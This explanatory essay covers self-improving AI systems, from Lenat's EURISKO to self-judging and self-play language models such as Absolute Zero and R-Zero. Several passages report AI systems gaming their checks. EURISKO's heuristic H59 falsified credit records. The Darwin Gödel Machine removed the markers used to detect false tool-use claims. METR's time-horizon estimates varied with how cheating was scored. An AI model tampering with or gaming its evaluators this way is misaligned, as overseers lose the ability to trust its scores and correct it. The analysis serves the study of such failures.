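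H59 exploited the scoring, but this heuristic could have done its damage without a high score, because it combined a sweeping judgment with the power to delete things. The judgment may not have been absurd, since for years most of the heuristics that Lenat's programs made had been bad. But a rule that is right about most heuristics can still destroy the few good ones that the search depends on.

EURISKO already had two ways to limit such damage. It could follow a sweeping rule with only some probability, as it did after the trouble with H12, and it could archive a heuristic instead of deleting it, as it did with R26. A program can do both without a person's help, as long as no heuristic can switch these precautions off.

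### A small body of protected code

Lenat found it particularly hard to prevent tricks like H59's in general, because any safeguard would also be code, and the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

He doesn't say what this code contained. To stop H59, it would have needed at least to control the credit records. This seems feasible, since EURISKO already logged which new units each heuristic created. Protected code could have used that log to fill in the creator's name, then rejected any later edits to it.

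The protected code is a lasting form of external direction. A person writes it once, but it affects every later cycle, and the program can't correct a mistake in it or adapt it to a new subject. EURISKO could replace a poor starting heuristic with a better one, but if its protected code had rewarded the wrong thing, EURISKO would have pursued it until someone changed the code.

Letting the system improve its evaluator as well would not remove this dependence. The system would still need some way to tell whether the new evaluator was better than the old one. If a second evaluator decides, the system must either protect that one from changes or judge changes to it with a third. Adding levels may help, because the top level may need only a few simple rules that people can check thoroughly, but those rules still come from outside.

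Protecting the evaluator from tampering also doesn't stop a program from finding designs that score well for reasons nobody intended. In the Traveller fleet game, a hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100 and 82 became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship, whereas a crew of 99 would have dropped to 10.

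Lenat says that EURISKO found loopholes in the rules, not insights into naval warfare. He wanted to win the tournament, so he had no reason to object. For someone designing real ships, the same results in the simulated battles would have been a failure of the evaluator. The tournament's organisers did object, and they changed the rules to remove the loopholes, for example by prohibiting the repair of damaged ships.

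### Why more search makes the problem worse

Suppose that 1 candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the score and that candidates are independent of one another. The chance that a batch of n candidates contains at least one exploit is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each candidate independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an exploit, the chance that a batch contains at least one is about 10% for 100 candidates and 95% for 3,000. Making exploits ten times rarer only delays the problem, because a batch of 30,000 then has the same 95% chance.

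Selecting by score also favors exploits. Suppose the scores of honest candidates follow a bell curve with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, and an exploit scores 999. Searching 3,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the typical best honest score from about 750 to about 850. It also raises the chance that an exploit takes first place from roughly one in ten to nearly certain, which would look like rapid progress to someone who saw only the top score.

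These figures are invented, and they leave out a feedback effect that could make the problem worse in a self-modifying system. If EURISKO had generalized H59 because it seemed successful, as it did with H12, it would have produced more heuristics like H59, and the share of exploits among new candidates would have risen. However, a system that checks its winners independently can use each exploit it finds to fix the score. More search then exposes flaws sooner, but the system still needs the independent check.

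### What a fixed evaluator can still teach

Lenat thought a discovery program needed a subject in which it could run or simulate experiments. He generally considered it an advantage for a subject to be unexplored. Exobiology, the study of life beyond Earth, was almost completely unexplored, but a program would have had no way to test its ideas. A human expert could sometimes stand in for a simulation, but Lenat thought this never worked quite as well as representing the subject inside the machine.

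A program that relies on a simulator can reformulate the knowledge built into the simulator but can't get beyond it. Lenat's example was that a program using a simulator of Newtonian physics might arrive at Lagrange's laws, which express the same physics in a different mathematical form, but not at Einstein's.

This is mainly a limit on judging. A program could well generate Einstein's formula for moving clocks as one variation among many. Under that formula, a clock moving at half the speed of light runs about 13% slow. In a Newtonian simulator the clock doesn't slow down, so the evaluator would reject the correct theory, and further experiments in the simulator would only confirm the rejection.

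But a reformulation can contain a great deal that nobody knew. The designers of the fleet game wrote its rules and analysed them with linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best choice under fixed constraints. They concluded that the best fleet had about 20 enormous ships. EURISKO used the same rules to find a fleet of 96 ships, most of them with small guns, that beat such fleets. Each ship had about 50 parameters with ten values each, which allowed something like 10⁵⁰ designs for a single ship, so people could write down every rule and still know very little about what followed from them.

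Mathematics is an even clearer case because a fixed set of axioms can have endless consequences. A program that checks proofs from those axioms won't run out of theorems to confirm, though the search may run out of interesting ones it can reach.

Some evaluators test the actual system instead of a model of it. When EURISKO compared the speed of EQ and EQUAL, it ran the actual Interlisp functions and so exposed a bug that Lenat didn't know about. If he had written a simulator of Interlisp from the manual, it would not have contained the bug. The limit on simulators therefore applies only to automatic tests that people have built from what they already believe.

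### Language models as their own judges

Many subjects have neither a simulator nor a proof checker. In these subjects, a language model can at least judge an essay, a plan or a line of reasoning, including its own. If checking an answer is easier than finding one, the model could learn from its own best work.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave this idea a precise definition and tested it. In their procedure, a model writes many answers to a question, grades them, discards those with low grades and then trains on the rest. They define the generation-verification gap as the improvement from grading and discarding alone:

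gap = average quality of the answers kept − average quality of all the answers

For example, suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct. If 50% of the answers it keeps are correct, the gap is 10 percentage points. If its grades are no better than chance, the gap is zero, and if its grades tend to favor wrong answers, the gap is negative. A related measure, the relative gap, divides the gap by the percentage of the model's answers that are wrong. In this example it is 10/60, or about 17%.

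If training reproduces the average quality of the kept answers to within a small error ε, the gain from one round of self-training is within ε of the gap. Comparing the gain with the gap therefore separates real self-improvement from other effects of training. In one experiment, two of the models improved by more than the gap after the first round, and Song and colleagues traced the extra gain to the models learning the required answer format.

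They tested Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not been further trained to act as assistants. Each model answered every question 128 times. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly all the grading methods. These models got some questions right, but their grading didn't identify which ones. For larger models, the relative gap rose with the amount of computing used in training, at least with the more reliable grading methods.

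The gap also depended on which models were paired. A stronger judge widened it, and a stronger generator narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to detect. If a loop improves its generator but not its judge, the judge is therefore likely to become less useful.

Questions of fact left almost no gap. Qwen-2 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters answered 14% to 41% of 3,610 trivia questions correctly, but grading their own answers improved the results by less than one percentage point. A model that never learned a fact has little to check its guess against. *The Future of Facts* (2026) has since studied the gap for facts specifically.

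Sudoku should be the opposite case, since checking a completed grid is much easier than solving the puzzle. But when Song and colleagues tested models on four-by-four grids, only the largest benefited from checking their own work. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved the puzzle in about 9% of attempts, and filtering its answers with its own checks raised this to about 26%. The 7-billion-parameter version solved about 2% and gained nothing, because a task being easy to check in principle doesn't help a model that can't carry out the check.

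When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle on a standard set of school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The rate was about the same for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. With a cruder grading method, in which the model only marked answers correct or incorrect, the gap disappeared after one round.

The likely cause is a loss of variety. After training, the models were more likely to answer a question correctly within a few attempts, but less likely to do so within many. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 90 times out of 100 and the right answer 10 times. If it can't recognise the right answer, training on the answers it prefers may eliminate the right one, and later rounds will have nothing correct to select. Training a model on its own majority answer favours the common mistake even more directly.

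The experiments also show that heavier selection by an imperfect judge can bring diminishing gains. In one grading method, the judge compared answers in pairs in a knockout tournament, and each round generally improved accuracy by less than the one before. Song and colleagues attribute this to the surviving answers being more likely to exploit the judge's errors. When the models graded answers out of 10, they gave 10 more often than any other score.

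Combining different kinds of grading helped somewhat. For the largest Qwen-2 model, three methods gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points when used separately, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points. An answer that wrongly passes one check may fail another. But all three checks came from the same model, so none of them could draw on knowledge the model lacked.

These results don't prove that every self-judging system will stop improving after three rounds. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and they worked on a fixed set of questions with no new information. They also changed only their weights, not the way they searched or graded. A more capable model may start with a larger relative gap and so gain more before it levels off. But in the range they tested, Song and colleagues found no sign that larger models could keep improving for more rounds.

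### Gaming the check in recent systems

A language model that can edit code can also interfere with its evaluator directly, as H59 did. This happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 program that rewrites its own code around a frozen language model. Its developers wanted it to stop falsely claiming that it had used certain tools. One version scored highly by removing the markers used to detect these claims, without solving the underlying problem.

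Cheating also makes it harder for outsiders to measure progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete about 50% of the time. In June 2026, METR reported that its estimate for one model ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. If a self-improving system used such a measure as its score and counted cheating as success, it could appear to improve greatly just by cheating more often.

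### Checks that run without a person

None of this requires a person to watch the loop. A proof checker tests every step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules. It works the same way whether or not anyone is supervising it, and it rejects an invalid argument however persuasive the argument is. Executed tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones, have a similar advantage.

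A sound check can also make large searches much safer. If one candidate in a billion could exploit a flaw in the checker, a search of 3,000 candidates would have about a 0.0003% chance of finding an exploit.

The Sudoku experiment suggests how much an exact check can add. A few lines of ordinary code can determine whether a four-by-four grid is correct. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 succeeded in 2.09% of attempts. If every puzzle were equally hard and every attempt independent, it would find at least one correct solution in 128 attempts about 93% of the time. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower. But the same model gained nothing from grading itself, so its grading probably limited it more than its ability to generate answers did.

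Automatic checks weaken the claim that self-modifying systems need continual human correction, but someone still has to decide what each check should test. A proof checker checks whether a proof establishes a given formal statement. If the person who wrote the statement made it trivial by leaving out a condition, the checker will accept a trivial proof.

Tests of code leave larger gaps because they cover only some of the possible inputs. For example, EURISKO replaced EQUAL with the faster EQ, which gives the wrong answer when two objects have the same structure but occupy different places in memory. If every test that should return true compared an object with itself, the replacement would pass them all and the program would run faster. Random inputs make such accidents less likely, and hidden tests make it harder to write code that merely reproduces the expected outputs. Both precautions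 work only if the system can't alter them, so they too belong in protected code.

EURISKO could test its fleets almost automatically by simulating battles, but it had no equally direct way to test a new heuristic. Lenat did part of the checking during the fleet work.

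## How much of EURISKO's success was its author's work

Lenat corrected EURISKO throughout the fleet work, so some of the credit for its victories is his. His reports make it possible to trace many parts of the winning design to either him or the program, though they contradict each other about a few.

The game was Trillion Credit Squadron, a fleet-building contest based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Its publisher, Game Designers' Workshop, ran the tournaments that Lenat entered in San Mateo, California, in 1981 and in Baltimore in 1982. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet and chose every ship's armour, engines, fuel and weapons. The fleet as a whole had to meet further conditions, such as being able to refuel. Lenat says that most battles were tactically trivial because the two fleets' designs largely determined the winner. This suited EURISKO, which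 could design fleets but needed a person to play them.

### What Lenat supplied

Lenat entered the 146 units by hand, at about half a page each, or some 70 pages in all. They described weapons, kinds of damage and the steps of a battle, and EURISKO used them to design legal ships and simulate combat.

Lenat's three simulation heuristics determined when to stop a battle. One way was to track the relative strength of the two sides. If the balance kept shifting towards one side, EURISKO could declare that side the winner without playing on. If the strengths barely changed for several rounds, it could declare a draw. These shortcuts let the program get through more battles, but they also built Lenat's judgment into the scores.

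The starting fleet had twenty large ships, each fairly fast and moderately armoured, with some small weapons and one enormous gun. Most human entrants brought something similar. Lenat told Johnson he had never played the game before the tournament and had only talked to people about it. His own idea of a good fleet was therefore conventional, and the winning fleet looked almost nothing like it. This is good evidence that the main design came from the simulations, not from Lenat.

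Lenat also chose the game, which suited a discovery program because it was barely explored and easy to simulate. A program's success in a subject its author picked as suitable is weaker evidence of how it would do in others.

### What EURISKO found

EURISKO began by changing fleets at random. The results soon showed that fleets did better with more ships, smaller ships and thicker armour. The program turned these patterns into narrow heuristics and used them to restrict later changes. Over many battles, it traded its ships' agility, or ability to dodge, for armour.

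EURISKO also found a more general heuristic, that the right choice in designing a fleet is nearly always close to, but not at, an extreme. The final fleet had 96 ships when the limit was 100, and most had an agility of 2, just above the minimum.

This heuristic could cut the number of possible ship designs from roughly 10⁵⁰ to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, by limiting each of a ship's 50 parameters to its two nearly extreme values. That is still far too many to simulate, and the heuristic doesn't determine which of the two values to choose, so EURISKO needed battles to find out.

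Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a wargamer's blog post, lists the 1981 fleet by class. Seventy-five of the ships were identical, with cheap hulls made from hollowed-out asteroids. Another 11 had more specialised designs, and 10 small craft travelled inside larger ships.

In a typical battle, EURISKO lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire, and the enemy lost 5 of its 20 large ships. After the second exchange, EURISKO had 70 ships and the enemy had 11. After the fourth, EURISKO had 46 and the enemy had 1. Each of the enemy's big guns usually sank at most one ship per exchange, so more powerful guns would not have helped much against so many targets.

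### The morning reviews

*Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) describes how Lenat ran EURISKO during June 1981. He started it each evening on one or more Xerox workstations and looked over its new ideas in the morning. The paper calls this a quick glance, which occasionally led him to give extra reward to an idea the program had undervalued. It doesn't mention the deletions that Lenat reports in his own 1983 paper.

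At one review for every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat would have reviewed EURISKO's results about 108 times over the 1,300 hours. He may have done so on fewer mornings, because three machines running overnight could produce up to 36 hours of results. Johnson puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000. If these took up most of the 1,300 hours, a battle lasted about 8 minutes on average, and each review covered roughly 90 battles. Lenat could not have studied that many closely in a quick glance, so he was probably judging EURISKO's conclusions more than the evidence for them.

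Lenat doesn't say how many heuristics he deleted or rewarded, or how many of those changes affected the final fleet. Deleting two minor rules a week would be a very different contribution from deleting half of what the program produced each night.

The best-documented intervention involved a tiny ship that enemies could not hit. In one simulated battle, an otherwise terrible fleet lost everything except this ship, an unarmoured and extremely agile lifeboat, which survived round after round. In his 1983 paper, Lenat says that including one such ship in the fleet became a strategy, but doesn't say who recognised its value. According to Lenat and colleagues, Lenat noticed the lifeboat one morning, EURISKO had not fully recognised its value, and "we made sure to include" one in the tournament fleet.

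The simulation heuristics may explain why the program undervalued the lifeboat. Two sides that can't damage each other keep the same strength, and EURISKO could count such a battle as a draw. But under the tournament rules, the lifeboat could also hold the front line by itself while the rest of the fleet withdrew, repaired its damage and returned.

EURISKO then helped counter its own discovery. Using a very general rule, it searched for a ship that could destroy such lifeboats, and eventually found one with no armour, slow engines, the best available guidance computer and a single huge accelerator weapon. Players usually ignored this weapon because its beam glanced off heavy armour, but it was easy to aim.

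None of these specialised ships fought in the tournament's earlier rounds. Lenat's second opponent did some calculations and resigned before firing a shot, and later ones gave up within two rounds of combat. His opponent in the final had a fleet more like EURISKO's, with heavy armour, low agility and few large weapons. But it had no fast ships and no way to hit one. Lenat explained that if EURISKO started losing, it could send out the lifeboat, repair everything else and effectively restart the battle, as many times as necessary. The opponent checked the figures and surrendered.

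The mass of armoured ships that EURISKO designed was therefore enough to reach the final. In the final, the opponent surrendered after Lenat explained how he could use another ship. That ship had appeared in EURISKO's simulations, but Lenat may have been the one who saw its value. The armoured ships might have won the match anyway, but the surrender left that untested.

Hobby Pages adds that the game had three national tournaments in 1981, with three different winners and no play-off. The other two winners had conventional fleets, and in the blog's view EURISKO's fleet would have beaten them. That seems likely, given how easily it beat similar fleets in San Mateo. But because its opponents there had such similar fleets, its early victories are closer to one test repeated several times than to a series of independent tests.

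### The 60/40 split

Lenat wrote that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO about 40%, and that neither could have won alone. He gives no calculation for these figures, which come directly after his description of the morning reviews. He then says that the program came up with all the innovative designs and design rules and recognised the significance of most of them, while he saw the significance of the rest and caught occasional errors.

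That division of work might seem to favour the program, so Lenat's larger share makes more sense if it also covers the 146 units, the simulation heuristics and the starting fleet, but he doesn't say whether it does.

If Lenat is right that neither he nor EURISKO could have won alone, his split can't measure how much each contribution affected the result, because removing either one turns the win into a loss. The Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work, averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could join. Whoever joins second adds the whole win, and each is second in one of the two possible orders, so the average is 50/50. Lenat's figure is probably an informal judgment about effort or inventiveness, and it is little guide to what would have happened without him.

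*Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the game was vulnerable to anyone who simulated many battles on a computer. If so, the win would reflect the game's weakness more than EURISKO's ability. One commenter thinks even Lenat's 40% estimate of the program's share was too high, since he was promoting his software. Another suggests that much of the benefit came from automating the tedious bookkeeping of a battle.

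The runner-up's result gives this argument some support. He reached the final with a fleet that resembled EURISKO's but was less extreme. The game's designers had missed such fleets in their own computer analysis, but they used linear programming, which can overlook good designs when a small change to a ship crosses a threshold in the rules and has a large effect. Their mistake therefore doesn't show that an ordinary battle simulator would have failed.

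The post proposes trying to repeat the result with standard methods, such as an evolutionary program that mutates fleets, keeps the winners and never changes its own heuristics. If this program produced a fleet as good as EURISKO's in a similar number of battles, EURISKO's ability to write new heuristics probably contributed little to the first victory. The case for that ability would then depend on what happened when the rules changed.

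### What survived the new rules

After the 1981 tournament, the organisers banned repairs, which made the lifeboat nearly useless and left little reason to carry the ship designed to destroy it. Lenat says that many of EURISKO's best designs and design rules became illegal or useless, but that most of its general heuristics about the game remained valid.

The clearest example is an earlier regional tournament, held in the San Francisco Bay Area in February 1982. According to Lenat and colleagues, the organisers announced a dozen rule changes only a couple of days beforehand. Victory now depended on the monetary value of the damage each side did, and a battle could last no more than 40 exchanges of fire. EURISKO produced a new design in two days, and its fleet won.

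The new design used large ships with huge weapons and no defences. A player could build 40 of them and send out one for each exchange. The enemy would sink it, but most players spent heavily on defence, so each enemy ship it damaged or destroyed was expensive.

The national tournament that July went similarly. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules only a week or so in advance, which would not have been enough time for EURISKO to find a winning design in the first year. Most ships in its 1982 fleet were very fast and unarmoured, whereas most in 1981 had been slow and heavily armoured. Another nearly defenceless design was important in the final, where Lenat's opponent again resigned without firing.

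The rule to test nearly extreme values could remain useful after this reversal because it applies to both ends of the range. "More armour is better" was a conclusion about the 1981 rules, and new rules could make it false. EURISKO also needed only two days in February, compared with about a month of nightly runs the previous June.

Some of that saving must have come from sources other than the learned heuristics. By February, the program already had its units, its simulation heuristics and earlier fleets to start from, and someone only had to enter the new rules. Lenat had also learned from playing in a tournament and spending weeks reading EURISKO's results. Lenat and colleagues say that without the learned heuristics, they would have had to start the slow process again, but they don't report a run that tested this by removing only those heuristics.

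The transfer was also between versions of the same game. Both published versions of the heuristic about nearly extreme values refer specifically to Traveller fleets. The successful transfer suggests that a system can sometimes adapt to a new problem with much less help than it needed for the original, but people still supplied the new problem and revised the simulator to match it.

### A change of level in chip design

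Lenat's work on circuits was a larger move, to a different subject. In July 1981, he began working with William Sutherland, who knew both AI and microelectronics, and James Gibbons, a Stanford professor who had built some of the first chips with several stacked layers of circuitry. Almost nobody knew how to design such chips well, so EURISKO had no expert heuristics to start from.

Some of EURISKO's material on electronic devices came from the fleet work. The creation records in its units show that Lenat made the unit for the set of all electronic devices by copying and editing the one for the set of all ships. EURISKO itself suggested making the unit for a typical device from the one for a typical ship.

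At first, the program described a device by how electric charges moved through different kinds of semiconductor. It quickly reinvented several standard components, including the junction diode and two kinds of transistor. The team found this unsurprising because they had chosen the building blocks and operations so that these components would have short descriptions. As with AM and Lisp, much of the success came from the representation chosen beforehand.

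Gibbons soon decided that this level was too detailed. Going further would have required many physical equations and heuristics for when to use each one. The team then considered describing only which parts of a circuit connected to which, but this allowed too many designs that nobody could build in three dimensions. They settled on a level in between, where every device was a stack of equal-sized tiles, each made of one of five types of material. Simple rules determined when electricity could flow between tiles. EURISKO was producing designs in the new format within a week, but people had diagnosed the problem and chosen the solution.

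Changing the representation wasn't enough. The team first had the program combine tiles without heuristics to guide it, and in thousands of hours it produced few useful designs. One of these was a compact flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. The researchers couldn't see why it should work, so they modelled it with ceramic shower tiles. While modifying its own code, EURISKO had introduced a bug that made it treat the two ends of the design as neighbours, with one end upside down. The circuit would work if someone twisted it and joined the ends to make a Möbius strip.

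The team then let EURISKO use about a hundred heuristics, including general ones from its earlier subjects. One was to make structures more symmetrical. Six of the first twelve devices were exceptionally valuable, and this heuristic was responsible for all six. The twelfth device could compute two logical functions at once, and copies of it packed together efficiently in three dimensions. Gibbons built it in his laboratory in April 1982, which was a much stronger test than EURISKO's own simulation. It is unclear from the article whether a person or the program originally wrote the symmetry heuristic.

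It is hard to tell how much the heuristics improved the hit rate because the published figures are inconsistent. Lenat and colleagues say that fewer than one in a billion unguided designs were good. They can't have measured this rate directly, because at 0.9 seconds per design the program would have needed about 250,000 hours to examine a billion. Elsewhere in the same article, they say that the frequency of valuable devices rose from one in 10,000 to one in 10. The rate in Lenat's 1983 paper, one in 500, matches none of these.

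Whether the heuristics sped up the search depends on which success rate is used. With heuristics, each design took about 30 seconds. At one success in 10, the program would find a valuable device every 5 minutes on average, compared with every 2.5 hours for unguided search at one in 10,000. At one in 500, guided search would take more than 4 hours per find, which is slower than unguided search. The rates may refer to different stages of the work or different standards of usefulness, so the device that Gibbons built is better evidence of success than any of them.

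It is sometimes unclear even who created parts of EURISKO's representation. Lenat and colleagues say that the program created a slot called IfSimulating after finding the same condition in many heuristics. But Lenat's 1983 paper lists IfSimulating among the 146 units that he and his colleagues had added by hand for the fleet game. Perhaps EURISKO found a new use for an existing slot, or perhaps one account is mistaken. In principle, someone could settle such questions by reading the MyCreator slots, after checking them for false entries like those made by H59.

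### Whether the corrections were necessary

Lenat believed EURISKO would eventually have corrected its own errors. If so, the morning reviews mostly saved time. The program did correct some mistakes without help, as with H12. If this was typical, a run without the reviews would have reached a similar fleet after more hours of computing.

The reviews may also have kept the program from getting steadily worse. EURISKO used its design rules to limit which fleets it would try next, so a wrong rule could prevent the experiments that would have exposed it. If EURISKO had concluded early that small ships were useless and stopped designing them, it would have had no new battles with them in which to discover the mistake. Bad heuristics could also produce more bad heuristics. H59, a worthless heuristic, rose almost to the top of the rankings and stayed there until a person investigated.

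A simple model with invented numbers shows why the published results fit both possibilities. Suppose EURISKO produces two bad heuristics from scratch every night. In one version of the program, copying adds 10% to the existing bad heuristics each night and the program deletes 30%, so without reviews their number levels off at 10. In another version, copying adds 30% and the program deletes 10%, so after 30 nights without reviews there are more than 2,300.

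Suppose a person deletes half the bad heuristics each morning. The number waiting for review levels off at about three in the version that can correct itself and at five in the version that can't. Someone who saw only the reviewed runs would find the two versions almost identical, even though the second needs the reviews and the first only benefits from them.

Lenat reports only fleet runs that he reviewed. A control would give EURISKO the same units, starting fleet and computing time but no morning corrections. Because the early changes were random, the comparison would need several runs with reviews and several without, and the resulting fleets would then fight one another. If the unreviewed fleets were worse after 1,300 hours, this would show that the reviews helped, but not whether they saved time or prevented a decline. To find out which, the unreviewed runs would have to continue for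 much longer. If Lenat was right about EURISKO's ability to correct itself, their fleets should eventually catch up. If they stayed behind however long the program ran, the reviews had supplied something that extra computing time couldn't replace.

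## Where new problems come from when the old ones run out

A program that has run out of open problems can only repeat old work or stop, even if its heuristics are good and its scoring is accurate. Extra computing time does little to help, and improving the heuristics or the scoring won't end the stall. The program needs a new problem, which either a person or the program itself has to supply.

### How EURISKO's agenda emptied

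EURISKO started with eight topics, and Lenat gives two rules for dividing a topic's agenda. One split an agenda into about three parts if it held more than four times as many tasks as the average agenda. The other split it in two if each of its tasks consulted more than ten times as many units as tasks elsewhere did. The Traveller agenda, which dwindled within days, therefore probably began when the game was generating plenty of work. Lenat thought a general agenda should take over some of the goals, heuristics and open problems of a dwindling agenda merged back into it, but in practice it inherited only the remaining tasks.

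Many of EURISKO's tasks were to focus on a single concept from the fleet game. It created one for each of more than a hundred concepts, so the list was long at the start. Working on such a task might lead it to modify the concept, look for analogies or study how ships used it. After that, the list could grow only if EURISKO found new concepts or new reasons to return to old ones.

EURISKO's agenda ran out of tasks even though its battles had tested only a tiny fraction of the possible ships. This may have happened because its fleets already beat everything it could build to oppose them. Its success under the new rules of 1982 suggests that its heuristics still worked and that only the problem needed to change. However, Lenat doesn't say when the agenda emptied, so it may not have been just before the rule change.

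### Who chose the subjects

Lenat wanted a subject to be unexplored and open to experiment or simulation. He also wanted it to have too many possibilities for anyone to search by hand. If one candidate in five were useful, Lenat writes, nobody would need an AI program to find them. But good candidates shouldn't be too rare either.

The subject should also have many heuristics and no good algorithm that makes them unnecessary. A program has to generate candidates, discard unpromising ones and evaluate the rest, and Lenat accepts a subject in which an algorithm can do one or two of these jobs, but not all three. His example of a poor subject is proving theorems in propositional calculus, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", because few heuristics apply there and people already know them.

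Each discovery a program makes leaves its subject a little better explored, and so less suitable for further work. Lenat thought younger fields were more promising, so he ranked graph theory above set theory and chip design above both. By his reasoning, a program will need a new subject from time to time.

People chose EURISKO's subjects, including the set theory it took over from AM, the fleet game and three-dimensional chips. EURISKO had some control over the order of its work. If a user selected a topic, the program gave it much more weight, but a highly rated task from another topic could still go first. EURISKO could also create topics by splitting an agenda, though these subdivided subjects it already had.

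Lenat tried to have EURISKO invent larger problems. After discussions with Herbert Simon in 1977, he planned for it to make up the rules of new games, simulate them and rate the results on criteria such as whether a game could end in a surprise and how many possibilities it offered. Ramano Rao wrote the first parts in the summer of 1981. Lenat still described this as current research in 1983, and he reports no game that came out of it.

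### POET and its obstacle courses

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that creates problems and learns to solve them at the same time. It pairs each environment with an agent learning to cope with it, and keeps generating new environments as the agents improve. What an agent learns in one environment can help solve a harder one. The test environments were two-dimensional obstacle courses for a two-legged walker, and POET could change the kinds of obstacle and their difficulty.

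Progress on one problem could lead to the next without anyone writing a list of problems. But the designers had fixed the kind of world in which problems could arise, so every course POET produced was an obstacle course for a walker. Wang and colleagues wrote that such algorithms could potentially create new capabilities without bound, but *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, describes the original as still struggling to balance creativity with optimization.

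### Absolute Zero: coding tasks with computed answers

A language model can draw problems from a much larger space, such as all the short programs it can write. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to set itself coding tasks and solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output. The model sees part of this information and has to work out the rest.

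Suppose the program sorts a list and removes duplicates, the input is [3, 1, 3] and the output is [1, 3]. Absolute Zero can turn this into three kinds of task:

- Deduction gives the program and the input and asks for the output.
- Abduction gives the program and the output and asks for an input that would produce it. Here [1, 3] would be as good an answer as [3, 1, 3].
- Induction gives several inputs with their outputs, plus a short description, and asks for the program. Half of the examples stay hidden, and the answer must work on those too.

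In each training cycle, the model looks at a few of its earlier tasks and proposes a different one. Python then runs the proposed program to see whether it works and to compute the correct output. The system rejects programs that use certain risky software packages or give different outputs when run twice. The model then tries to solve the remaining tasks, and Python checks its answers. Finally, reinforcement learning updates the model at both proposing and solving tasks, making rewarded outputs more likely.

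A correct solution earns a reward of 1. The reward for proposing a task depends on s, the share of the model's attempts that solve it:

reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The model therefore gets no reward for proposing tasks that it always or never solves. The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the model can still sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favors tasks of moderate difficulty. A task the model solves half the time gets 0.5, and one it solves once in ten attempts gets 0.9.

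The loop started with one trivial program, which returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say it could have started without it. Training raised the scores of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialised for code from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics. The average of the two scores rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-curated problems used 57,000 of them and averaged 48.6, though it scored higher in mathematics.

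The benefit depended on the model that people supplied. The average score rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter coding model and by 13.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. On tasks like those used in training, the two larger coding models were still improving after 200 training steps, while the 3-billion-parameter one appeared to level off. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 from curated problems.

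"Zero data" therefore means that people wrote no training problems or answers. They still supplied the pretrained model, the three kinds of task, the reward formula and, most importantly, Python. The model can be wrong about how difficult or useful a task is, but Python will still reject a wrong output.

### R-Zero: questions with majority-vote answers

Many subjects have no equivalent of Python for checking answers. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without one. They took turns training two copies of a language model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them.

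The Challenger goes first. For each question it writes, the Solver produces ten answers, and the most common one becomes the official answer. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger's basic reward is

1 − 2|p − ½|

This is 1 if five of the ten agree, 0.4 if eight agree and 0 if all ten do. A penalty discourages repetition. For instance, if a quarter of the questions in a batch have very similar wording, each of them loses 0.25.

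The updated Challenger then writes 8,000 questions. The Solver answers each one ten times, and R-Zero keeps the questions where three to seven of those answers agree. The Solver trains on these questions and receives a reward of 1 whenever it gives the official answer. The next round begins with the improved Solver.

Huang and colleagues ran four rounds with three sizes of Qwen3 model, which had these average scores on mathematics benchmarks:

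| Parameters | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| 4 billion | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |

All three models finished well above where they started, but most of the improvement came in the first round. The largest model gained 6.49 points by its peak, 5.48 of them in that round. The larger models peaked later, and Huang and colleagues conclude that greater size delays the decline but doesn't prevent it.

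The official answers also became less reliable. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and used GPT-4o, a stronger model, to determine the correct answers. R-Zero's answers were right 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions were also getting harder. The first-round Solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly, but only 47% of the third round's. The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o makes mistakes too, but a fall of 16 points is too large to be explained by which questions were sampled.

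R-Zero's design makes such a fall likely. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 40%. A vote among ten attempts, with ties broken at random, then picks the right answer about 73% of the time. If the two percentages are reversed, the vote is right only about 27% of the time. Voting therefore reinforces the model's more common answer, whether or not it is right. R-Zero looks for questions on which the Solver's answers are split, because the Solver learns most from them, but the vote is least reliable on these questions. In Absolute Zero, the answers come from running the programs in Python, so they are no less accurate when the programs are harder.

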